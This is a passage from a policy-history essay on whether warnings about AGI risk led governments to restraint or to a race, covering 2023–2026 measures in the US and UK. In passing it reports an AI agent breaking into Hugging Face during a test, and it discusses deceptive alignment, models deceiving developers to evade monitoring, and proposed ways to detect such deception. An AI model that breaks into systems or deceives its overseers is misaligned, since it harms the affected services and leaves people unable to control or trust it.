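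Britain's change of direction is better evidence that the fear was mistaken than the absence of a crash programme. A government may decline to start a crash programme for many reasons, including saving money or believing it can buy AGI from OpenAI later. It is harder to see why a government that had just become eager to race would turn its best-connected AI team towards testing. Still, Britain was never likely to win such a race, and its ministry continued the promotional work in another office.

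No such programme appears in the public record, but one could exist in secret, as people who held the fear would expect. How much the lack of a public programme by October 2024 proves also depends on how quickly a government that wanted AGI would have acted.

*The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) disputes the claim that officials heard the warnings at all. Alfour, who devised a lobbying plan for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, thinks that most policymakers have never heard of AGI or extinction risks. He has a stake in this view because his plan depends on it. The view is compatible with Schumer's question, since a few senators can know the slang while most of their colleagues have never encountered the idea. If Alfour is right, the calm of 2023 and 2024 is weak evidence of how a well-informed legislature would behave. It is stronger evidence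 of how presidents and prime ministers would behave, because they were the most likely to have heard the warnings, and a crash programme needs only a few people at the top to want it.

### An essay against the sleeping society

On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, Matthew Barnett, a researcher at the AI forecasting institute Epoch, published *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, an optimistic account of what governments were doing. Barnett (2023) argued against what he called the assumption of an inattentive humanity, the belief that society would either miss the danger until too late or do little about it.

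He found the assumption throughout the stories people told about AI risk. In one by Marius Hobbhahn, a terrorist uses AI to make a virus that kills about a thousand people, a model tries to escape from its data centre, and the public forgets each episode as fast as it forgets an oil spill. Stefan Schubert had objected that people understand oil spills and would be much more frightened by harm from a new technology that gets stronger every year. Yudkowsky had described an older version in a 2011 debate, in which a small team in a basement builds a program that improves itself and takes off within weeks or hours, so governments would have nothing to notice beforehand.

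Barnett responded to this by listing Biden's executive order, the British summit, the one-sentence statement on extinction, the congressional hearing, the press coverage and the pause letter. These all came while AI was still fairly harmless and had hardly affected the economy. He expected rules to become stricter and broader as the systems improved and the public grew more afraid of losing control of them.

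The list is weaker than it looks, because only the order, the summit and the hearing were government actions, and the order was two days old. The statement and the letter are warnings, and press coverage spreads warnings.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had told Barnett that governments would never adopt tests robust to "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well when tested because it has worked out that it is being tested. Barnett disagreed, and gave a probability of 60 to 90 per cent that the United States would adopt safety regulations before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. If AI transformed the world before then, he put the probability at 75 to 94 per cent.

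He had specific requirements in mind. A developer might test the model inside a simulation, or get it "drunk" by altering its weights and then question it. A second model might serve as a lie detector. Researchers might read the first model's motives from its internal workings, or make many slightly different copies in the hope that an honest one would expose the rest. He did not claim any of these methods was foolproof.

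His reasons were that people think ahead, often listen to experts, and naturally care about not being killed by a machine. He also thought AI would improve visibly over years, giving regulators time to study how it fails. None of these reasons is specific to AI deception, and a sceptic could point to dangers where all of them applied and governments still did too little.

Schubert also collected the reactions of people who had followed the subject for years. Aaron Bergman asked whether he was crazy to think that, five years earlier, anything as good as the executive order would have seemed about 1 per cent likely. David Manheim felt the same and was increasingly convinced that the world was getting into position to deal with the risks, though it could easily fail. Peter Wildeford thought that AI was advancing faster, and the policy response was much better, than expected. Schubert drew the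 harshest conclusion, that people this surprised must have seriously misunderstood how society works.

These reactions reflect the forecasters' low expectations at least as much as the order itself. The forecasters had expected almost nothing, so a reporting duty looked impressive to them.

### Why this does not settle whether warnings start a race

Barnett was arguing against people who expected governments to ignore AI. His essay does not discuss a race between states or argue against people who expected one. Their expectation is nearly the opposite, since they assume that officials will take an interest in AI and worry about what those officials will do next.

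Taken alone, evidence that officials paid attention is mildly bad news for anyone worried about a race. A race can start only if officials hear a warning and believe it, and the essay makes both look more likely than many people had assumed. Any good news has to come from what officials did in response. The essay cites three government actions, one of which (the order) was partly about keeping America in the lead.

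People who feared a race wanted less public campaigning because governments might respond by building AGI. Barnett did not share that fear but also wanted less campaigning, because he thought governments would regulate AI anyway and might do it badly. His example of bad regulation was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which made it illegal to break a digital lock even where the copying itself was lawful, and which some people blame for discouraging research on cryptography. He wanted experts to make the rules well targeted, since he thought rules would come without much help.

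Samuel Martin's comment on the essay, under the name SammyDMartin, addresses the question of a race more directly. He thought that people had seen governments ignore AI in 2021 and concluded that governments were incapable, when officials had not yet understood the evidence. He expected officials to act on their beliefs once they understood it, though not necessarily well. That is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether warnings start a race, because an official who believes that AGI is both near and controllable would act on that belief too.

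### MIRI turns to governments

MIRI was the most striking convert to working with governments. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the theory that a smarter machine would be more moral. Yudkowsky gave up that theory, and from about 2003 the institute worked on how to make such machines safe. By the end of 2020 its leaders judged that their latest research push had largely failed. In 2023 they put policy and public communication ahead of research, and Malo Bourgon became chief executive. By 2024, Stewart reports, the institute was also hiring a team to work out the technical side of regulation.

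The institute gave two reasons. The first was that its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected. In a poll that autumn, its researchers' median guess was that AGI was nine years away. The second was that officials and the public had been more receptive to the argument than the institute had expected. People outside the field had responded well to Yudkowsky's interviews and his TIME article, Hinton and Bengio had spoken out, and senators had taken notes while Bourgon talked about extinction.

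MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood far better what they were doing. Failing that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decided to. Its leaders thought that even this was very unlikely to save anyone, but that every other plan they knew of was even less likely to work. One colleague dissented on the record, arguing that MIRI was better at research than at lobbying and that substantial regulation within one to three years was too much to hope for.

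MIRI's change of mind is decent evidence that officials would listen, but it doesn't show that MIRI had once feared a race and then stopped. MIRI said it had not focused on governments because an international halt had looked too hard to negotiate and enforce. Like the optimists of November 2023, it was correcting its low expectations of how much attention governments would pay.

Nor did the institute get what it asked for. By October 2024 no government had adopted a halt, or the power to order one.

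### Language models or advocates

Barnett thought the timing of the government measures "strongly suggests" that impressive language models prompted them, more than any special push by effective altruists, a movement that included many of the people warning about AI. A commenter replied that people worried about AI safety had put a huge amount of work into these measures, and that the world would be in a very different situation without it. The commenter concluded that they should keep at it.

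If officials were responding to ChatGPT rather than to the warnings, 2023 was not much of a test of whether warnings start a race, and the record can't show that warnings lead to restraint.

Another commenter looked at places where fears of extinction had less influence. China regulated deepfakes and recommendation algorithms in 2022 and generative AI in 2023, and the European Union drafted its AI Act before such fears were common. Governments are evidently willing to regulate AI without any talk of extinction. But the same commenter thought that such talk had influenced key parts of Biden's order, and that without it the order would have looked more like the White House's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The order's definition of a dangerous model supports this, since it includes escape from human control.

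Ulrik Horn, also replying to Barnett, pointed to a survey that ranked two institutes concerned with extinction risk above Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, as think tanks on AI. Siebe Rozendal did not trust the ranking because several obscure institutes had done well in it. He thought the groundwork had mattered in another way, by letting famous scientists such as Bengio and Hinton read up on the arguments and then say in public that they were worried.

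Britain offers a cleaner comparison than any of these. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were already on the market when ministers gave the taskforce its first remit, which was mainly about capability, in April 2023. Between then and Hogarth's appointment in June came the extinction statement and a good deal of lobbying, but no comparable leap in the models. The language models can explain why Britain wanted a taskforce better than they can explain why it changed direction. This favours the advocates, though one case with several things happening at once is not proof.

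### How long the restraint lasted

In another comment on the essay, Harrison Durland asked how often a burst of political talk leads to real action, and how often governments delay that action, weaken it and move on to the next crisis. Greg Colbourn was worried that a moratorium had not been up for discussion at Bletchley, and thought officials were tolerating a risk of catastrophe a thousand times higher than they would accept from nuclear power.

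The record up to October 2024 gives their doubts some support. Only two of the main measures put duties on AI companies. One was the EU's AI Act, which the Commission had proposed two years before the warnings. The other was Biden's order, for which the warnings deserve more credit. It required companies to send reports, and Trump rescinded it after less than fifteen months.

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, expected in *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* that Trump would restore part of what he had cancelled. He did so only in a loose sense. His order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a scheme that lets developers give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. Developers need not take part, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance, according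 to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

Rescinding the reporting duty weakens the claim that warnings produce restraint, at least restraint that survives an election. It does not show that the fear was right, because a government can cancel a reporting duty without starting a race.

### The forecast three years later

In April 2024, Barnett went further than he had in the essay. He wrote in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a running forum thread, that he expected a strong response to AI even if effective altruists did nothing, and that he thought too much regulation was more likely than too little. He found it hard to name a single technology that society clearly regulated too lightly. Ryan Greenblatt named synthetic biology and research that makes viruses more dangerous, and said that AI itself was massively underregulated. He argued that a foreign power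 might steal an AI able to speed up AI research tenfold, which would be terrible for American interests. This is an argument for regulation, but an official could easily take it as a reason to get such an AI first.

California's SB 53 comes closer than any other American law to addressing the forecast on deception. It became law on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also report "critical safety incidents". According to a California Assembly analysis, these include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and that the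 state can seek up to $1 million per violation.

A binding California law now treats deception by an AI as a serious incident, which many people in 2022 would have found hard to believe. But *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, says the law has "no rigid testing regime". A developer must report deception that it discovers, but it doesn't have to look for it, for example by building a lie detector. The forecast was about requirements to uncover deception, and on that reading California has met perhaps half of it.

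Congress has been busier than in 2023 but has passed little. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). After Democrats won both chambers in November, one of its two authors was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

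Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a powerful system to slow down or stop. Schubert had predicted this sort of alarm, and the bill's speed fits the view that visible events move politicians more than advocates do. Its drafting also fits the worry about sloppy rules. It covers systems that companies offer to others, and incidents outside structured testing. The breach that prompted the bill began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, so on its face the bill would not have covered it.

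Forecasters disagree about how likely the US is to require AI safety testing. In August 2025 Metaculus' *Will community prediction rise for AI safety checks* (2025) showed a 35 per cent chance of compulsory federal safety checks before 20 January 2029. Mantic's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025*, a copy of a prediction market page from early 2026, showed an 82 per cent chance of testing requirements for frontier models by 2028. It gave the same figure for American rules on uncovering AI deception before 2035, near the top of the range Barnett had offered. The questions are worded differently, but not differently enough for both sites to be well calibrated on federal testing.

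His forecast has eight years to run. It looks more likely to come true than it did when Trump rescinded Biden's order, but it is not yet close. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026, would make government review compulsory before release. Reviewers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, MeriTalk reports, but these checks do not include deception. Any such bill would also need enough votes to override a veto or the signature of the president, whose own order rules out compulsory clearance.

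## The view that the race came later

On 19 November 2024, a commission that advises the United States Congress asked it to fund something like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Two months later, President Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI, which ended the requirement to report on the largest models. In July 2025 his administration published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race", and in November he announced a national AI effort that he compared to the Manhattan Project. Someone who had not warned officials for fear of starting a race could conclude from these events that the fear was right and the race had only come later.

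On this view, a warning leads to a race in steps, and officials need not go through all of them within a year. In 2023 most officials had only come to believe that something important was happening. They took advice from the people who had warned them, so they set up testing institutes. But the warnings had also helped to make AI a subject for presidents and prime ministers, and it remained one after the summits ended. Other officials then took up the subject and asked who would have the technology first. If that is what happened, the calm of 2023 and 2024 was just the interval between the warning and the response, and it is no evidence against the fear that warning governments starts a race.

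Some people who worried about AI safety saw it this way at once. In a forum thread on the commission's report, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, a commenter described crying about it all day, because an arms race was about the least safe approach to AGI, and added, "And we contributed to this." The commenter was thinking mainly of "Situational Awareness", a 2024 essay series in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast a government project to build AGI, and less of the 2023 warnings.

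### A Manhattan Project on paper

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000 to study what trade with China means for American security, and to recommend laws. According to its *Recommendations* page, the commission's mandate is to report and advise, so it cannot start a programme itself. Cleveland (2024), in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, announced that the members had approved the 2024 report unanimously and had voted 10 of its 32 recommendations particularly important.

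In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission put AGI first, asking Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" it. The commission wanted the government to have the authority and money to sign broad, multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the American system for defence orders. A supplier has to fill DX orders before lower-rated and civilian ones. The system rests on the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to make companies report their test results.

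The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's proposal came closer to a crash programme than anything else in this period. It was urgent, it had a single technical goal, and the state would have paid for it. Companies would have done the work, but the Manhattan Project also relied on a company, DuPont, to build and run its plutonium reactors. But the proposal had no budget or law behind it. Martina and Tong (2024), who covered the report for Reuters, noted that the commissioners gave no specific investment strategy, and Congress never set the programme up. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg says in *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations* that the commission generally takes a hard line on China and that Congress often does not act on its recommendations. A year later, the commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025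 Recommendations* (2025) opened with a proposal for a single agency to deal with China's evasion of export controls and sanctions.

The evidence for the recommendation was thin. The full 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages that recommend racing to build it. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but he and his colleagues had published no evidence of a Chinese AGI project. His claim also fit poorly with their own key findings, which were that the United States led in AI models and total computing power, that it and its allies were ahead in advanced chips, and that China's success in AI was mixed. The commissioners did describe earlier Chinese crash programmes, including Project 596, which produced an atomic bomb in 1964, so they may have assumed that Beijing would approach AGI the same way.

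They were also unsure what they were asking for. They defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain, and added that these systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first part of this definition describes AGI, but the second describes something close to superintelligence, so nobody could have told when the programme had succeeded. The report also referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that has never existed.

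People in Washington took notice anyway. *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, called the commission well respected there and said its first recommendation lit up every AI policy researcher's phone at once. Another commissioner, Randall Schriver, spoke as if the race were a settled fact. Biden and Xi Jinping had just agreed in Peru to restrict the role of AI in the use of nuclear weapons. Schriver approved of such talks, but told Al Majalla that "the reality is that both sides are racing" (*What an even more hawkish China policy could look like*, 2024).

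The weakness of the evidence at least partly supports the view that the race came late. People who feared a race had never assumed that officials would need good evidence of a rival's project before wanting their own. A bipartisan body voted unanimously for a race on the basis of a few sentences about AGI, much as those people had expected. But the commissioners cited rivalry with China as their reason, not the danger that AGI might pose to everyone.

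### Trump cancels Biden's order

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) listed it among 78 measures, between an order on Covid vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions over the West Bank. Trump justified the list as a whole by complaining of diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", and gave no reason related to AI. He also told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda within 45 days, including the October 2024 memorandum on AI.

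Three days after revoking Biden's AI order, Trump issued a replacement. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes up barely more than a page of the Federal Register. In it, Trump made it American policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, competitiveness and national security. He also wanted AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

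Trump did not mention AGI in either order, and neither order started a programme or provided money. He did not mention China in the replacement either, which is odd if he was starting a race against it. He removed a restraint and announced a goal, though the goal does belong squarely to what Karnofsky called the competition frame, and Trump dropped Biden's accompanying language about safeguards.

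Trump explained the revocation in a December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry". Biden's order had asked the largest developers for little more than reports. The December order was mostly about state AI laws, which Trump told the Attorney General to challenge in court. It removed obstacles for companies but did not set up a government project.

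### Paris, and two new names

The third international summit met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The French hosts had named it the AI Action Summit months before the American election, so the series had begun to drift away from safety before Trump won. The series was "becoming less and less about safety", as NPR put it when introducing the report by Shivaram (2025). Vice President JD Vance completed the shift when he told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, "the title of the conference a couple of years ago" (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*).

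Vance set out four priorities: to make American AI the world's standard, avoid excessive regulation, keep ideological bias out of AI, and make sure AI helps workers (Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025)). He said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories, The Washington Times (2025) reported. He also promised to stop authoritarian governments from stealing AI and using it to strengthen their armies and spy services (Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described the speech as a sign of a widening three-way rift over AI. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's closing statement, which China signed.

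Vance didn't announce any orders or funding in the speech, but it is good evidence of what the new administration thought. It supports the fear that warnings would start a race less than it first appears to. People who feared a race expected officials to believe the warnings about AGI and to want AGI because of them. Vance talked about AI as a large industry that Europeans were about to destroy with regulation, and none of his four priorities was about AGI. He had apparently heard the warnings and dismissed them, and an official who dismisses the idea of superintelligence has no reason to order a crash programme to build it.

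Three days after the speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology minister, said that it would concentrate on serious security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, complained that national security had been used as a pretext for regulation for too long. The centre would still test models, if their developers agreed, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it would study foreign systems.

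Both institutes kept testing AI after they were renamed. Neither renaming brought a remit to build AI or a large new sum of money. Britain's taskforce had once had a remit for AI capability, which the government could have restored if it had wanted a project of its own. The new names do show that officials in both capitals had come to prefer avoiding the word "safety".

### The Action Plan

Trump's advisers published their plan on 23 July 2025. It contains more than 90 policy goals under three headings. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, summarised these as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Trump wrote at the front of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that rivals were racing to exploit AI and that America had to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Marco Rubio,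 the Secretary of State, called winning the race "non-negotiable" in the White House's press release (2025). Rubio and two of Trump's AI advisers signed the plan's introduction, and the second footnote in a copy posted by Chiang cites Vance's speech in Paris.

The plan contained no budget, since only Congress can appropriate money. Its goal was dominance in general, which a country can achieve by selling the most AI chips and models without ever building AGI. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described the plan in *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025) as a roadmap for "unleashing private sector-led innovation". That falls short of a crash programme, because no state office would direct the work. The government was promising to interfere less with the companies and to help them with permits, power and exports.

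The administration's 2025 plan kept some of the caution of 2023. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* lists research on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), evaluations, national security assessments and biosecurity among its priorities. The administration took up what Amodei had asked the Senate for in 2023 on the lead in chips and the science of testing, but left out the compulsory tests he had also wanted. Samin had predicted that officials would listen selectively, in roughly this way.

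### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 Trump signed the order that came closest to a crash programme that year. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) opened by describing a race for "global technology dominance" and called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It put the Secretary of Energy in charge. The Energy Department grew out of the Manhattan Project and runs the national laboratories.

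Trump told the department to build a single computing platform, the American Science and Security Platform. It would bring together the laboratories' supercomputers, the government's scientific data and AI models trained on them. AI agents would test hypotheses and run parts of the research, in some cases through robotic laboratories. The deadlines were short:

- Within 60 days, the secretary had to list at least 20 scientific problems of national importance, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology, quantum computing and chips.
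- Within 90 days, he had to identify the computers available for the work, and within 120 days a first set of data and models.
- Within 240 days, he had to review which laboratories could let AI direct experiments.
- Within 270 days, in August 2026, he had to try to show the platform working on at least one of the problems.

So the state directs the work, and it is in a hurry. The other parts of the definition are missing. Trump named no sum, and seven times he made some or all of the work depend on the money Congress made available. Nor is there a single technical goal like General Groves's, which was to build a bomb. The Energy Secretary got at least 20 problems and permission to revise the list every year. The U.S. Department of Energy said the aim was to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) listed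 three broad themes: energy, basic discovery and national security.

The order does not mention AGI. Trump asked for scientific models to speed up work on materials or reactors. But he also wanted "dramatic acceleration in AI development", and a platform able to train large models could be used for other purposes. A later president who wanted a state AGI project would find the computers and data already in one place, along with a department used to working with the companies. The Genesis Mission was a research programme in 2025, but it could become the foundation for a crash programme.

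### The private money

The very large sums of 2025 were private. On 21 January, the day after Trump revoked Biden's order, the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle joined him at the White House to announce Stargate, a venture to build data centres for OpenAI. They promised to invest up to $500 billion over four years, about fourteen times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. Trump promised to help them get electricity, but the government did not provide the capital, choose the technical goal or own the result.

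Stargate therefore does not count as a state programme, despite its size. A government eager for AGI might still be content with it, since a president can pursue the race by clearing the way for private investors and avoid a fight with Congress over the money. On that reasoning, the government's help for private builders is better evidence of whether it wanted to win than the absence of a crash programme, which shows rather little.

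Biden had also provided that help. On 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office, he signed an order on AI infrastructure, mainly to let companies build data centres on federal land. Trump revoked it in July and replaced it with his own order on data centres, as CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records. Both presidents thought America needed more data centres, though they disagreed about safety reports.

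Specialists who wrote about state AGI projects in 2025 still treated them as hypothetical. In May, Barnett and Scher (2025) described four possible futures in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. (This is Peter Barnett of MIRI, not Matthew Barnett, who wrote the optimistic essay of 2023.) In the future they called a "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and takes control of its development worldwide. In "Light-Touch", companies build it and the government mostly leaves them alone. They thought the world of 2025 resembled "Light-Touch". In September, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, likewise found that private companies were doing the work "with very little government oversight".

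But neither paper expected this to last. Barnett and Scher thought governments would get more involved as AI became important to their armies and economies. Hastings-Woodhouse thought the American government might seek more control as it became more aware of what AI meant for national security, and cited the commission's proposal as an example. She added that a president might use the Defense Production Act to direct so many chips to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers dispute whether he could do this without Congress or the courts. These forecasts repeat the old fear that warning governments would lead to a race, but place the race in the future.

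| Measure | Money | Was AGI the goal? | Main reason given | Crash programme? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's recommendation (November 2024) | No sum named | Yes | Rivalry with China | Yes, had Congress enacted it |
| Revocation of Order 14110 (January 2025) | None | No | Diversity policy, borders, climate | No |
| Replacement order (January 2025) | None | No | American dominance in AI | No |
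| Vance in Paris (February 2025) | None | No | Growth, jobs, dislike of regulation | No |
| UK institute renamed (February 2025) | No large new sum | No | Security and crime | No |
| US institute renamed (June 2025) | No large new sum | No | Innovation and national security | No |
| Action Plan (July 2025) | No budget of its own | No | A race with China and other rivals | No |
| Genesis Mission (November 2025) | No sum named | No | Technological dominance, faster science | No, though the state directs it |
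| Order on state AI laws (December 2025) | None | No | American dominance in AI | No |
| Stargate (January 2025) | Up to $500 billion, private | Yes, for OpenAI | Investment and jobs | No, because it is private |

By the end of 2025 the American government had done about half of what people who feared a race would have predicted. Officials openly justified AI policy on grounds of national power, and they had dropped the main restraint from 2023. They had not put exceptional amounts of public money into building AGI, and as far as outsiders could tell, no state office was trying to build it.

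### The reasons officials gave

If the warnings had caused the turn toward a race, we would expect some trace of them in what officials wrote. An official might have argued that China must not be the first to get a technology that could wipe out humanity. Physicists made a similar argument about the atomic bomb in 1939. This is the most natural way for a warning to lead to a race, but none of these officials gave it as a reason. The commissioners cited competition with China, Vance cited economic growth, and Trump cited American dominance.

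This is decent evidence against a causal link, but not conclusive. Officials do not have to list everything that influenced them, and saying that AGI might kill everyone would be a poor way to promote a programme to build it. The commission also probably got its definition of AGI from someone else, since specialists in Chinese trade do not ordinarily write about machines that surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. People who build AGI and people who fear it both talk like that, and in 2023 some people belonged to both groups. The commissioners could have picked up the idea from the Senate testimony, from Aschenbrenner or from the companies, and their report does not show which.

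A few academics assert a link. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) wrote that close ties among Vance and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen had helped to move the extinction-risk agenda "into the center of US policymaking". They also pointed to Trump's alliance with Elon Musk, who had called AI humanity's biggest existential threat as early as 2014. They made the claim in the introduction to a review of 81 academic papers about AI risk, which was not designed to test it. Vance's remarks in Paris count heavily against the claim, as does their own description of Andreessen as a tech accelerationist, someone who wants AI to develop faster. Musk signed the pause letter and had influence with Trump, but if he warned Trump of the danger in January 2025, Trump still revoked Biden's order.

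### Other explanations for the turn

The 2024 election explains most of what happened in January 2025. Trump had said in late 2023 that he would cancel Biden's order, and the Republican platform repeated the promise in July 2024, on the grounds that the order held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. If Kamala Harris had won, the order would probably have survived, even though the warnings would have been the same. Trump also saw AI as a contest before the 2023 warnings. In February 2019, during his first term, he signed an order called "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence".

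But the election cannot explain the commission's report. The commission's members came from both parties, they published two weeks after the vote, and their chapter on technology draws on a hearing from February 2024. Cleveland attributed their unanimity to a "strong bipartisan consensus" on China. Biden's memorandum of October 2024 and his order on data centres came out of the same consensus. It had been growing stronger for years before anyone testified about extinction, and it is the best single explanation for why so many officials wanted to win the race.

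DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made the consensus more urgent. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that could work through problems step by step nearly as well as OpenAI's best public one, and it claimed to have trained its models cheaply. A week later investors panicked, and the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. Trump called it a wake-up call. The dates contradict the common account that DeepSeek started the race. The commission reported two months before R1 came out. Trump revoked Biden's order on the day of the release, as he had long promised, and signed the replacement before the markets reacted. DeepSeek can help explain the tone in Paris and in the Action Plan, and perhaps why nobody in power tried to bring the reporting duty back.

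The companies were making the argument from China before DeepSeek and made it more loudly afterwards. In November 2024 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, told a Washington think tank that the United States faced a "compute gap". The phrase recalled the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, though it had far fewer. While Helberg sat on the commission and called for AI companies to get government contracts, he was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells to the military.

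In February 2025 the White House asked for ideas for the Action Plan. OpenAI replied in March that DeepSeek showed how narrow America's lead was, and asked for relief from state AI laws and freedom to train on copyrighted work. Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chips and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. Altman, who had asked senators for a licensing agency in May 2023, told another Senate committee two years later that requiring companies to get approval before a release would be disastrous.

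The best evidence for the view that the race came later is that some of the people who had warned about extinction were now lobbying for speed, and had officials' attention partly because of their 2023 testimony. But if they persuaded officials, they did so by talking about China and jobs. They would have wanted cheap power and light regulation even without the warnings, and as the makers of ChatGPT and Claude they would have had little trouble getting meetings.

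The warnings played a more direct part by leading to safety rules, or proposals for them, that provoked a backlash. California's SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped to draft, would have made developers of the largest models test them and answer for catastrophic harm. Companies and investors fought it hard, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance's Paris speech for rejecting "risk-averse" European regulation in favour of innovation without permission. Shivaram reported that Trump had been criticising Biden's caution in the same spirit.

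On this account, the warnings helped cause the turn because officials objected to the prospect of regulation, not because they learned how powerful AGI would be and tried to build it, as people had feared. The backlash also had other targets. Much of Biden's order was about discrimination, privacy and jobs, and Trump's complaints about social agendas were aimed at those parts rather than at the reporting of dangerous capabilities. When the backlash succeeded, it mostly returned federal policy on frontier models to where it had been before the warnings, with no compulsory reports. That is a loss for anyone who wanted restraint, but it does not make a race more likely than it would have been without the warnings.

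Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wrote in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that officials' interest in safety had "waxed and waned dramatically", and took the change from Bletchley to Paris as the best illustration. She suggested new governments, more urgent business, and a growing sense of competition over AI as possible causes. Her account of the same two years does not describe a race. Only the last of her suggested causes has much to do with one, and she did not list the warnings as a cause.

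Whittlestone's account fits Britain better than the view that the race came later. British ministers in 2025 had stopped wanting to talk about safety, but they were not trying to beat anyone to AGI. Her account also fits Vance, who was bored by the subject rather than frightened into acting. It fits the commission badly, because the commissioners had not lost interest in AGI. If 2025 was the delayed result of the warnings, the race should have kept getting worse, whereas if interest comes and goes, it could return. Whittlestone thought a striking new capability or a high-profile failure might bring it back, and she advised people to have proposals ready for that moment. It came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

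## The view that 2023 was too weak a test

The events of 2023 may be too weak a test of whether it is safe to warn governments. If so, they don't settle the dispute between optimists, who cite the calm of 2023 and 2024 as evidence that it is safe, and people who think the race came late, who cite 2025 as evidence against. ChatGPT and the warnings arrived within months of each other, so nobody can tell which officials were responding to. The United States already saw AI as a contest with China before the warnings. Eighteen months may also be too short for a warning to produce a crash programme, as it was for Albert Einstein's letter about uranium, the most famous warning of this kind. Nobody seems to have made the whole case in print, though its parts are familiar.

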